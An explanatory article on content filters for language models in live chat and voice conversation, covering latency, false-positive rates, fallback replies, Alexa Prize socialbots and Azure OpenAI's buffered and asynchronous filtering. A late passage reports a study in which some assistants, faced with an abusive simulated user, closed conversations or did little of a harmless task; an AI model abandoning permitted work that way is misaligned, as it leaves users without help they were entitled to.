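# Content filters on large language models in live conversation

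## What a content filter does and what a live conversation needs

A large language model is a program that produces text or speech by predicting each piece from everything before it. Companies that host these models usually run a second system, called a content filter, that checks messages or replies against a content policy and can block them. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model produces. A filter rejection occurs when either filter blocks a message or reply, entirely or partway through. The fallback is whatever the system does in place of the missing reply.

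In a live conversation, typed or spoken, a person is waiting for a reply, so the system has to act almost at once. What it does affects how natural the exchange feels as well as how safe it is.

### The path of one exchange

When a caller asks a voice assistant a question, software turns the speech into text, the input filter checks the text, and the model begins a reply. The output filter checks the reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. A typed chat skips the speech-to-text and synthetic voice steps.

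LiteLLM, a program that sits between applications and model providers, runs its input filter right after transcription at every turn, according to its manual, *Realtime API Guardrails*. That works if the model waits for the transcript. Many newer speech models take in the audio directly, and OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of the latest utterance can arrive after the reply has begun, so an input filter that reads transcripts may act too late. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that developers can turn off automatic replies and check the user's words first, though this adds some delay. One version of OpenAI's toolkit, described in OpenAI's *Guide*, supports only output filters for live speech.

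Output is harder to filter because the reply is unfinished when the filter has to check it. Most systems stream replies, showing or speaking them while the model is still producing them. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice this creates for operators. They can hold text back until the check finishes (buffered filtering), which adds delay, or release it at once while the check runs (asynchronous filtering). With asynchronous filtering, the user may see or hear part of the reply, called the exposure window, before the check finishes.

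Filters vary a lot. The crudest is a list of forbidden words or patterns, which Google Cloud's *Guardrails* offers for both user input and replies. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models uses trained classifiers that sort text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at one of four severity levels (Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*). ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, lets customers write a rule in ordinary language, such as a ban on financial advice, and a small language model checks every reply against it (ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*). Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) attaches a detector to the conversational model's internal activations. The detector does not change how the model generates text, and it adds 0.82% to 2.26% to the total running time on a model of about 100 billion parameters.

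### Rejection, refusal and failure

A user who reads "I can't help with that" can't tell where the sentence came from. The model may have written it, which is called a model refusal and involves no filter. A filter may have blocked a different reply, and the application showed this sentence instead. Or a server may have timed out, and the application showed the one apology it uses for every kind of error.

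The underlying software does send different signals. In Anthropic's Claude API, a model refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a filter rejection during streaming arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Input that fails validation produces an error code. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* confusingly uses "refusal" for both the model's act and the filter's. Microsoft returns an error for a blocked prompt but a normal response marked "content_filter" for a blocked reply. An application that shows the same apology for every error will therefore present a policy decision as a technical failure.

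Users can also mistake an unfiltered reply for one that passed the filter, because the two look the same on screen. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and only an error note in the accompanying data records this.

Whether the model or a filter declined also affects the next turn. A conversational model generally works from the history that the application sends it each time. If the model refused, that history includes the refusal, so the model can respond sensibly when the user asks "why not?". A filter is a separate program that blocks a reply after the model has written it as normal. If the application deletes the blocked reply, the history contains a question with no answer. If the application keeps it, the model continues as though the user had read it. Either way, the history has no record of the block unless someone adds one.

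Vendors have built tools that can give the model an explanation of why the filter acted. OpenAI's speech toolkit includes a text field for this explanation. ElevenLabs removes the offending turn and inserts an instruction before the model tries again. The instruction can contain both the rule and the blocked text.

### Errors and the threshold

A typical filter first produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. At each position in a text, *PGuard* computes a probability for each category of harm, given everything up to that point, and flags the position when

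P(category | text so far) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. It uses separate thresholds for different categories, and for queries and replies. Lowering τ catches more harmful text and also blocks more harmless text; each harmless message or reply that the filter blocks is a false positive. Raising τ spares the harmless text and lets more harm through, and each such lapse is a missed detection. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, no threshold gets rid of both errors.

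In a test of 1,805 harmless prompts in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, a widely used open filter, rejected 33 (1.83%), while two rival detectors rejected three and one. The rivals used more permissive detection rules, but they also stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that scores whole conversations. It raised false alarms on 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary chats at one threshold and on 20.0% at a lower one. The detector's design also matters. A variant trained to disregard a conversation's surface style raised no false alarms with its threshold set to the same 90% detection target.

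Rates per reply sound small, and conversations are long. Suppose a filter blocks 0.5% of harmless replies, each independently of the others. One reply gets through with probability 0.995, and forty in a row get through with probability 0.995^40, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one false block in forty replies is therefore

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%.

At Llama Guard's 1.83%, the same sum for forty harmless prompts gives 52%.

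Real blocks, however, cluster strongly by subject rather than occurring independently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of filters trained from written rules, found a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set.

Clustering changes this result. If 2% of conversations are on subjects where the filter blocks a quarter of harmless replies, and it wrongly blocks none in the other 98%, the average is still 0.5%. But only about 2% of forty-reply conversations then contain a false block, and those contain about ten each. The 18% figure would overstate how many people are affected and badly understate how many false blocks each of them sees.

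False positives may also vary by language. One developer complained in a forum post titled *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that harmless phrases set off the filter much more often in French than in English, though this is a single complaint without counts.

One block can also lead to more in the same conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a rejection, or to clear the history, because continuing without a reset leads to further rejections. Presumably the offending text stays in the history and triggers the filter again. A user who gets one false positive and carries on is therefore more likely than average to get another.

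### What makes an exchange natural

Naturalness here means how closely an exchange matches human conversation in timing, relevance, voice and continuity. A filter rejection can damage any of the four.

Timing is the best-measured part of live conversation. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, studied ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid talking over one another and leave little silence between turns. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the mean gap before an answer to a yes-no question was 208 milliseconds, and averages ranged from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds, though the usual round figure is about 200.

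People in conversation reply faster than they could prepare an answer if they waited for their turn. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that people need over 600 milliseconds to produce even a single new word, so listeners must start preparing while the other person is still talking. A machine that starts work only after the user stops talking is therefore already late before any filter runs.

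Listeners also read meaning into silence. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and in experiments listeners began to infer reluctance at around 600 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira reproduce a telephone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question, "Probably not." These findings concern conversation between people, and listeners may make more allowance for a machine. Still, they can't tell from a pause alone that a filter caused it.

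In *SentGuard* (2026), checking one sentence takes 36 milliseconds on average. Retell AI, another seller of voice agents, says its filters add about 50 milliseconds. ElevenLabs gives a delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds when the agent waits for the filter before replying. That delay alone can be as long as the usual gap between speakers in human conversation, or more than twice as long.

Comparing a filter's character count with what a listener hears requires converting characters to seconds. At 150 words a minute and about six characters per English word, including the space, speech runs at 900 characters a minute, or about 15 a second. OpenAI's speech toolkit checks a reply every 100 characters by default, which is nearly seven seconds of speech. But the model usually produces the transcript faster than the voice speaks it, and OpenAI says the filter can often cut in before the user hears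 the unsafe part. ElevenLabs warns that when its agents don't wait for the filter, a little audio can slip out before a block, often under half a second, which is about seven characters or one word.

A turn in a conversation is relevant when it fits the turn before it. A question calls for an answer, and an offer calls for an acceptance or a refusal. A stock reply written to cover every blocked question will fit most of them poorly.

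A consistent voice depends on both sound and manner. Google Cloud says its monitoring software can detect "speaker shift", a fault in which a synthetic voice sounds different over time, and OpenAI doesn't allow a change of voice once a session has produced audio. A chatty assistant that turns legalistic for one sentence has also changed voice, even if the sound is identical.

Continuity means that later turns can build on earlier ones. When a user interrupts an OpenAI voice model, the system deletes the unplayed part of the reply from the conversation record so that the model can handle a question like "what was that last thing?". When a filter cuts speech off mid-sentence, the record should likewise contain only what the user heard.

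### Fallbacks, and the trade-off behind them

Once a filter has blocked a reply, the system has five basic options:

- Silence: nothing replaces the reply, or a half-spoken sentence just stops.
- Scripted reply: the system gives a sentence that people wrote in advance.
- Regeneration: the same model produces a new reply, perhaps with a note about what went wrong.
- Model fallback: a different model answers the blocked request.
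- Ending the conversation: the system hangs up or closes the chat.

Products differ in what they allow after a reply is blocked. Retell AI substitutes a placeholder sentence and the call continues. Anthropic recommends retrying on another Claude model. ElevenLabs allows up to three regenerations, but only if the agent waits for the filter before speaking, which ElevenLabs advises against on voice calls. In its recommended voice setup, the only available response to a blocked reply is to end the call. If such a filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of replies, independently, it would wrongly end nearly one in five calls of forty replies.

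Dialogue researchers have described the tension in two ways. Dinkar (2023) calls for research on the trade-off between a system's naturalness and the safety of deploying it. Her example is Google Duplex, a system that made phone calls for users and hesitated the way people do. It sounded so natural that the people who answered believed they were talking to a human, and Google was widely criticized. In that case the naturalness itself was the hazard, whereas Kavumba and colleagues describe a tension between safety and responsiveness, because checking takes time and text released before the check ends may do harm.

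A filter's operator faces the second version every day. It is a real trade-off when setting the delay and the threshold, but much less of one when choosing the fallback. A false positive makes the conversation less natural and prevents no harm, and an operator can replace a clumsy fallback with a better one without letting through any reply that the filter would have blocked.

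## Scripted replies in the Alexa Prize chatbots

Some of the best records of what people do when a filter blocks a conversation come from the Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge, which Amazon ran between 2016 and 2023. University teams built spoken chatbots, or socialbots, for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the fifth and last round set a target of a coherent conversation of at least 20 minutes and a user rating of at least 4 out of 5. Users in the United States who said "let's chat" got one of the competing bots at random and could rate it afterwards. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, found offensive language from users in more than 10% of one bot's conversations.

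Amazon restricted what the bots could discuss. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve areas that teams in the fourth round had to filter: alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence. Read broadly, "society" could cover most of what a social chatbot talks about. Bots also had to send users elsewhere for medical, financial or legal advice, and had to answer signs of distress with standard replies that Amazon supplied, according to *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021). Amazon tested each bot before release and could suspend or disqualify one that gave offensive replies.

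### CASPR and the word "bond"

CASPR, a bot from the University of Texas at Dallas, shows the simplest way to meet such rules, with one filter on the user's input and another on the bot's proposed replies. After Alexa's speech recognition turned the user's words into text, CASPR compared the text with a list of sensitive phrases covering the twelve areas. If it found a match, it gave a scripted reply and ended the turn. Otherwise, several reply generators each proposed a reply. CASPR removed any sensitive proposals and ranked the others, and Alexa's voice spoke the top-ranked one.

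The phrase list blocked far too much. When users mentioned James Bond, the bot refused to continue, because it checked each word separately and "bond" was on the list as a financial term.

The team fixed this by looking for names first and treating each one as a single unit. The same sentence then becomes *I*, *love* and *James Bond*. Since "James Bond" isn't on the list, the sentence passes, while "should I buy a bond?" still triggers the filter.

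This works only when the software recognizes the name. On a public set of film-related text, the team's own name finder caught 63% of film titles and 61% of actors' names. Names it missed were treated as separate words. Amazon's recognizer, which CASPR also used, handled common names well, so the remaining errors probably involved mostly obscure ones.

The team also read through past conversations and exempted phrases that had caused false positives, including "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". It trained a classifier to tell factual questions from open-ended ones, and let all the factual ones through. Both changes could make the filter miss content it should catch. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a drug is factual, but it is also the kind of medical question that bots were meant to avoid under the rules.

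Users still got generic replies after saying a listed word, which annoyed them. Basu and colleagues added 272 children's jokes and some random news items to get past such moments, and report that fewer users quit. CASPR's rating rose from 1.5 to around 3 during the competition, but the team was adding other modules in the same months, so the rise can't be credited to the jokes alone. The team also had to limit the jokes because Amazon discouraged bots that mainly told jokes.

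In late March 2021, the team added neural networks for recognizing names and sensitive words, along with a new way of generating replies. Conversations improved, but replies slowed down and users left sooner. The team then replaced most of the unnecessary logic with custom modules trained on smaller datasets, which made replies faster again.

### How a blocked reply can vanish

CASPR's output filter caused much less trouble than its input filter because the socialbots usually had several replies to choose from.

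Viola, a chatbot from the University of Southern California, requested replies from several neural dialogue models at once on most turns. It called one of Amazon's models five times in parallel, with a one-second limit. It then discarded replies that were offensive, repeated something it had already said, or claimed human activities such as shopping for dinner. A ranking model chose the best of the remaining replies.

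A user can't notice a rejection in this arrangement. The replacement already exists, so it causes no extra pause, and it answers the same remark in the same voice, without an apology or a change of subject. There is also no exposure window, because the bot chose its whole reply before Alexa spoke any of it.

If a filter blocks each candidate with probability *p*, independently of the others, it blocks all *n* of them with probability

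*p*ⁿ.

If the filter rejects each candidate reply with probability *p* = 20%, a bot with one candidate has no usable reply on 20% of turns. With three candidates, that falls to 0.8% if the rejections are independent. The real figure is higher because all the candidates respond to the same remark, and a crude remark tends to get several of them rejected together.

Cho and colleagues had people label the candidate replies that survived Viola's filters, and a little over half were good. In the test set, turns with more than one surviving candidate had eleven on average. But 297 of the 785 turns, or 38%, had just one, and when a bot has only one reply, blocking it leaves nothing to send. Presumably a template supplied the reply on many of those turns, as it did for the greeting.

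False positives also matter less when a bot has spare replies, because one with ten other candidates can lose a few harmless ones. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), Amazon's overview of the fifth round, describes a test in which a team from the Czech Technical University had a language model play an abusive user and talk to several dialogue models. The team's classifiers flagged 10–20% of the replies as possibly unsafe, and about a third of the flagged replies were harmless.

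Picking a different reply doesn't help when the filter wrongly flags the user's own words. Viola used one classifier to check both its candidate replies and what users said, and the version that Amazon supplied flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" as offensive. If one of Viola's candidate replies had contained that phrase, the bot would have picked another, and the user wouldn't have noticed. But a user who said it would have heard a scripted line about the bot's discomfort. The team replaced the classifier.

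Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which came second of nine in the fourth round, shows what happened when the candidates ran out. It had separate generators for food, films, sports and so on, plus a neural model whose offensive and repetitive outputs it discarded. Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, set out the order of its fallbacks:

1. If no generator produced a suitable reply, the bot used one from the neural model, with any questions cut out.
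2. If that failed too, it used a line written in advance, such as "Sorry, I don't know how to answer that".

The questions were cut because the neural model kept producing ones unrelated to the topic, which disoriented users. The order covered every kind of failure, so a user who heard the apology might have run into a filter or a crashed program.

The neural model took just under a second on average and up to two seconds at worst, whereas people usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. Chirpy Cardinal therefore requested a neural reply at the start of every turn, whether or not it would need one. Most systems that request a new reply only after a block, like the storytelling robot described later, make the user wait longer while it is generated.

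### What to say to an offensive user

A chatbot needs a scripted reply for when the user's words trigger the filter. Two groups of researchers tested the options and got quite different results.

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked onlookers to judge chatbots' replies to abuse. They searched 600,000 conversations for abuse, condensed what they found into 109 typical remarks, mostly sexual, and tried these on a range of systems, including Alexa, Siri and several research chatbots. They sorted the 2,441 replies into types. Then 472 crowd workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

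Raters scored polite refusal highest, at 0.480. An example is "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." Giving no answer came second, at 0.445, but the raters were judging written exchanges, and users may find silence harder to accept in a spoken conversation. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) came last. Most of the response types in between scored too close together to rank.

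The average scores conceal differences by rater age and type of prompt. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes only 0.308, compared with 0.445 from those aged 25 to 34, so a bot that copies CASPR's jokes may do worse with older users. Evasive replies such as "I'm still figuring that out" ranked first as responses to sexual demands but tenth as responses to questions about the bot's gender or sexuality.

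Li and colleagues measured what users actually did next. From May to August 2020 they ran an experiment inside Stanford's socialbot, collecting 13,276 conversations with offensive remarks. When a user said something that matched a list built from 500 common offensive utterances, the bot chose one strategy for the whole conversation and drew its replies from scripts for that strategy. The main results were:

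| Scripted reply | Conversations | User offended again | Further turns if the user did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid ("I'd rather not talk about that") | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.1 |
| Ask "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 |
| Avoid, then change the subject | 1,759 | 46.6% | 13.5 |
| Object to the remark, then change the subject | 1,859 | 47.1% | 12.3 |
| Sympathize, then change the subject | 1,814 | 43.2% | 13.1 |
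| Avoid, use the user's name, then change the subject | 860 | 40.6% | 16.3 |

To change the subject, the bot asked a question such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" The question halved the rate of repeat offences, while the sentence before it changed the rate by only a few percentage points. Without the question, about 92% of users offended again, and the rest left the conversation after roughly one more turn.

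If the bot only refuses, the user has to decide what to say next, and a user who has just been testing it with obscenities will probably try another obscenity. Adding a question to the refusal gives the user something else to respond to.

The benefit of using a name is less certain. The bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves may differ from people who don't. The name didn't help on its own, since 93.8% of users offended again when the bot avoided the subject and added their name. Chi and colleagues still chose replies that combined a calming statement, the user's name and a new topic for the next round.

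The two studies conflict over plain, polite refusals, which onlookers liked best but users ignored. Such refusals look dignified on paper, but a live conversation has to continue after them. On the narrow question of how to keep a conversation going, the behaviour of real users is much better evidence than the opinions of onlookers.

The Stanford study doesn't settle what a bot should say to offensive users. More than half of the offensive remarks in the study were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default. Li and colleagues warn that changing the subject to music may teach users that such remarks have no consequences.

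In the fifth round, a team from Madrid argued that users feel unheard when they bring up a controversial topic and the bot changes the subject. The team's bot classified the user's remark by type and target, then invited the user to say more without giving opinions of its own. Johnston and colleagues report that users gave a mean rating of 3.328 where this module applied, compared with 2.949 without it. The averages don't show whether the two groups of users were otherwise alike, but the gap is large for a contest in which ratings were between 3 and 4.

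These results are consistent if the best script depends on the user. The trigger in the Stanford experiment was right 91.7% of the time, so nearly all the users had been offensive, and distracting them made sense. But a user who wanted to talk about James Bond and is asked about musicians instead has lost a legitimate topic. None of these studies tested scripts separately on false positives, and a filter can't single out those cases either, because it has no way to tell which of its blocks are mistakes.

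### The case for and against scripts

The great advantage of a script was that Amazon could check its exact wording before release, so no filter had to check it again during the call. This mattered most when a user seemed to be in distress, because an improvised sentence could do damage. A script was also ready immediately, while Chirpy Cardinal's neural model needed about a second.

Repetition is the most obvious cost. Viola chose at random from several templates, which helps less than one might expect. With five versions of a line, chosen at random each time, the chance that three blocks in one conversation include a repeat is

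1 − (4/5 × 3/5) = 52%.

False positives cluster by subject, so a user who is blocked once will often be blocked several times. Programmers can easily delay repetition by having the bot use all five versions of a reply before repeating any, but a user who keeps returning to a blocked subject will soon exhaust them.

Irrelevance is harder to fix. A single scripted line for every blocked remark about finance can't address the particular remark, and it is even less relevant when the filter has mistaken a remark about a spy film for one about finance. To use more specific lines, developers have to predict more situations and build a filter that can distinguish them. Chirpy Cardinal partly solved this problem for conversations about personal troubles by having people write the opening of a reply, such as "That sounds frustrating. I hope that", and the neural model finish the sentence. This makes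 the reply more relevant but its content less predictable, so the ending needs to be filtered again.

Scripted replies also reflect any bias in the blocklists that trigger them. Chirpy Cardinal's team blocked certain racial, religious and other identity terms as conversation topics because it expected those conversations to go badly. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly designed list can marginalize communities by blocking subjects that people should be able to discuss. Polite wording does little to help a user whose own religion is on the list.

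### What language models changed

By the fifth round, large language models were generating much of the bots' conversation. Teams had earlier used hand-written conversations for common topics and neural models as a fallback. Johnston and colleagues write that some strong bots in the fifth round had little or no hand-written material. *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) reports that one of them, GauchoChat from the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the open model Vicuna for most of its replies and won the main prize.

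Stanford's team won the science prize with a compromise in which a large language model wrote conversation paths in advance, totalling more than 2,000 steps, so that people could inspect and correct them. Conversations that reached the most general of these steps scored an average of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for those that didn't, although users who stayed long enough to reach them may already have been enjoying the conversation more. The method keeps the known content and speed of scripts while removing much of the labour of writing them.

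Amazon has since moved its university contest from chatbots to "trusted software agents" that write code. The current contest is called the Nova AI Challenge.

Today's models can answer an abusive user without a script. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on harmless tasks in July 2026, with a simulated user who moved from frustration to sustained abuse over five turns. Each model had 48 such conversations, and other models classified the replies. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had closed 24 of its conversations, sometimes saying "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." GPT-5.5 had closed none and was still working on the task in 38. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 and offered further help in all 48, but did any of the work in only seven.

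The models write these replies themselves, so any that decline a request are model refusals, not filter rejections. They suit the conversation better than a stock line could, but an operator can no longer read them in advance, and switching to a different model may change how the product treats an angry customer. Most of the newer systems also lack the spare candidate replies that the socialbots had. They usually produce one reply and show it as it is generated, so if a filter blocks it, no other reply is ready.

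## Azure OpenAI: checking text before or after it is shown

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service hosts OpenAI's models for companies that build applications on them. Microsoft filters users' messages and the model's replies by default. Customers choose whether the output filter checks text before or after the user sees it.

### What the default filter blocks

The main filter rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default threshold, so the filter blocks anything rated medium or high. Any customer can move the threshold to low, which blocks more, or to high, which blocks less, and can set separate thresholds for messages and replies. One of Microsoft's pages wrongly calls low the "least restrictive" setting. Turning the filter off requires approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for it, and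 Microsoft isn't taking on new managed customers.

Microsoft gives "You are the bomb!" as an example of safe text. Its example of low severity is a message from a bereaved person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The default filter lets that message through, but a company that chose the strictest setting would block the request for help.

Some of the definitions are hard to reconcile. Violent terms in a history lesson are rated safe, but references to the Holocaust are rated medium even when they don't endorse it, so text from a history tutor built on the service could be rated either way. Wishes about suicide are also rated medium, which causes problems for the simulated patients described later.

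Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages, including French, and warns that quality may vary in others. But the filter can still misjudge French text. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer's complaint, gives the example of a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask whether the user preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter labelled it medium-severity sexual content.

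Other detectors give a yes-or-no answer. By default, one looks for jailbreaks (messages designed to make a model break its rules), another for replies that reproduce known text such as song lyrics, and a third for replies that reproduce public source code. A detector for personal information in replies is off by default.

### Two signals for the developer

A developer has to handle two kinds of rejection, and they look quite different to the application.

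If the input filter blocks a message, the request fails with HTTP status 400, the web's standard code for a bad request. The error message in Microsoft's example reads "The response was filtered", which is confusing because the user received no response.

If the output filter blocks a reply, the request still succeeds with status 200, and only the finish reason field shows the block. This field normally contains "stop", meaning the model finished, or "length", meaning it reached a token limit. After a block it contains "content_filter". An application that isn't streaming usually gets no text with this signal, while one that is streaming has already received everything up to the block.

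Developers can easily handle the first case and forget the second. Microsoft's own sample program for its .NET programming platform catches errors and prints their messages, but doesn't check the finish reason. A blocked reply isn't an error, so the program would presumably print whatever came back, whether half an answer or nothing.

Developers can also request several replies at once. The filter checks each one separately, so blocking one doesn't stop the others. This would provide spare replies like those that let the Alexa Prize bots reject a candidate without the user noticing. However, Microsoft's *Performance and latency* recommends requesting only one, because extra replies can slow the response. If developers instead regenerate a blocked reply, Microsoft charges for both the new attempt and the text produced before the block.

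### Buffered filtering

Azure's default is buffered filtering, which Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes as a loop:

1. The model writes text into a buffer.
2. The filter checks the buffered text.
3. If the text passes, Azure sends it to the application as one chunk and starts on the next.
4. If it fails, Azure sends a rejection signal instead and the reply ends.

The user never sees unchecked text, but a reply can still stop in the middle if the first two chunks pass and the third fails.

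The drawback is delay. Microsoft gives the total time for a reply as

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens),

where a token is a word or part of a word. Streaming doesn't shorten the total. It feels faster because the user can start reading at the first token instead of the last. Buffering takes back some of that advantage. If the buffer holds *B* tokens and the check takes *c* seconds, the user first sees text after roughly

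time to first token + (*B* × time between tokens) + *c*.

If the buffer is as long as the reply, the user might as well not have streaming.

Something like this seems to have happened to a developer who posted in June 2024 in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*. The log showed a first chunk, an 18-second gap, and then all the remaining text at once. Switching to asynchronous filtering fixed the problem.

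This is an individual report, but others describe the same pattern. 陆 (2023), in *problem with streaming chat api*, complained that Azure's text arrived in whole lines, while OpenAI's own service streamed it smoothly. Another user suspected that the filter was the cause. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, suggests asynchronous filtering or a smoothing tool when text arrives "in big chunks". Smoothing makes the text appear more evenly but can't make the first chunk arrive sooner.

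It's harder to say how much the filter delays a voice agent. In *How does Azure gpt vs Open AI gpt has such latency difference?*, a developer reported waiting 1.5 to 2 seconds longer per turn with Azure than with OpenAI directly. One respondent estimated the filter's share at 100 to 300 milliseconds and suggested that distant servers might explain much of the rest, but nobody in the thread measured either delay.

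However, bursts of text matter less in speech than on a screen. A synthetic voice speaks about 15 characters a second, so a 300-character chunk takes 20 seconds to speak. If the next chunk arrives within that time, the listener hears continuous speech and notices only the wait before the first words. Buffered filtering may therefore suit voice agents better than complaints about chat windows suggest, as long as the first chunk is short.

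### Asynchronous filtering

Customers who can't accept the delay can choose asynchronous filtering, which works as follows:

1. Azure sends each token as soon as the model produces it.
2. The filter checks the text in parallel.
3. From time to time, Azure sends a message that contains no new text, only a verdict on a stretch that it has already sent.
4. If the filter finds a violation, Azure sends a rejection signal and stops the reply.

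Each verdict gives the start and end, in characters, of the text it covers. It also includes a "check offset", the point up to which the filter has fully checked the text. Microsoft guarantees the rejection signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

Microsoft's guide includes two sample replies that show how late a filter result can arrive. In the first, a user asks "What is color?" and gets an answer of about 530 characters. The last filter result arrives after the message that marks the answer as finished, so an application that stopped reading at that message would miss a late rejection.

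In the second example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them. Azure first clears a 991-character stretch of the output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, then blocks the same stretch in its next message as protected text. By then the user could already have that text on screen, and an application would have been wrong to treat the first verdict as final.

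Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over what its models produce, but this promise may not cover text that the filter flags only after it is shown.

Microsoft recommends buffered filtering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends asynchronous filtering for internal programming tools and writing assistants, where speed matters and the application can remove text after showing it. A voice agent doesn't fit either description well, because it needs speed more than a chat window does but can't remove a sentence the caller has already heard.

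### What 1,000 characters means on a screen and in speech

A passage of 1,000 characters is about 167 English words, or one long paragraph, and takes about 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. But the user can skip to the worst sentence or take a screenshot before the filter returns its result.

Models usually write much faster than a voice speaks. Speaking 1,000 characters takes about 67 seconds, which would be a dangerously long exposure window on a phone call if the text arrived at that pace. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, another user timed a reply of 340 characters, apparently from OpenAI's own service. Once it started, the reply took 0.94 seconds to arrive, or about 360 characters a second, while a voice would need 23 seconds to say it.

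Suppose the model produces *g* characters a second and the voice starts speaking at the same moment as the model starts writing. If an offending passage begins *x* characters into the reply, the signal should arrive by the time the model has written another 1,000 characters, which is at (*x* + 1,000)/*g* seconds. The voice reaches the passage at *x*/15 seconds. The listener therefore hears none of it if

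(*x* + 1,000)/*g* < *x*/15, which means *x* > 15,000/(*g* − 15).

In the worst case, the passage comes at the start of the reply, and the listener hears up to 1,000/*g* seconds before the voice stops.

| Characters produced per second | Longest exposure in speech | Listener hears none of a passage that starts after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (as fast as the voice) | 67 seconds | no such point |
| 60 | 17 seconds | 333 characters (22 seconds of speech) |
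| 360 | 2.8 seconds | 44 characters (3 seconds of speech) |

With a fast model, the limit on how much harmful speech a user could hear falls from more than a minute to a few words, and often to nothing. This holds only if the application stops the voice immediately and discards the audio waiting to be played. The calculation ignores network delays, which would lengthen the exposure, but many verdicts will arrive well before the 1,000-character limit, which would shorten it.

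If an application displays text as soon as it arrives, a fast model only shows the user the same 1,000 characters sooner. The application could instead display text at reading speed, using a smoothing tool like AI SDK's. The filter would then have as much time to check the text before the user sees it as it has when the text is spoken aloud. The other way to shrink the window is to reach a decision earlier, and the models in the next section are trained to judge partial text for that purpose.

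### Reports from live bots

Developers have also complained on support forums about what the filter blocks. Their individual reports can't show how often such blocks happen, but they describe the consequences in some detail.

*Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* (Rehman, December 2025) reports that the filter sometimes blocked or altered messages in which users gave personal details such as phone numbers. This interrupted live conversations, left follow-up emails without transcripts, and caused text messages to go out with wrong or default values.

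A Microsoft moderator blamed the default medium thresholds and suggested a custom filter or, failing that, an application for modified filtering.

That explanation is doubtful, because a phone number contains no hateful, sexual, violent or suicidal content. Microsoft says the detector for phone numbers is off by default and checks only replies. Perhaps one of the harm classifiers misfired, or something else in Rehman's system was at fault. The moderator didn't examine a blocked message, so the cause is unclear from the thread.

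JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, described a similar problem with an assistant that searches a forensic engineering firm's case files. When users asked about forklift accidents, the descriptions of injuries triggered the violence filter, and the reply failed with a message about an aborted "stream buffer". JDA pointed out that the same descriptions appear in court records and insurance claims. The error looked like a software fault, so users had no reason to think that rewording the question might help.

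Developers have also complained about OpenAI's own speech service. In *Realtime API*, one who was transcribing and translating ordinary conversations in other languages found that some replies ended as "incomplete", with the content filter as the reason. Another had the same trouble only after adding instructions longer than a few sentences, so the language may not have been the cause.

### Text the user has already seen

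When a rejection arrives partway through a reply, the application can leave the fragment on screen, delete it, or replace it with something else.

With buffered filtering, an application can reasonably leave the fragment on screen, because all of it has passed the filter. The fragment still needs an ending, since a sentence that stops halfway looks like a lost connection. With asynchronous filtering, the fragment may include the offending passage, and Microsoft recommends that the application redact it.

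Everything before the check offset has passed, so the application can keep that part of the reply and remove only the rest. Azure counts characters from the start of the prompt, not the start of the reply. In the sample about color, the question is 14 characters long but the first verdict starts at position 44, apparently because the count includes some hidden formatting. An application that subtracted only the length of the question would cut the reply in the wrong place.

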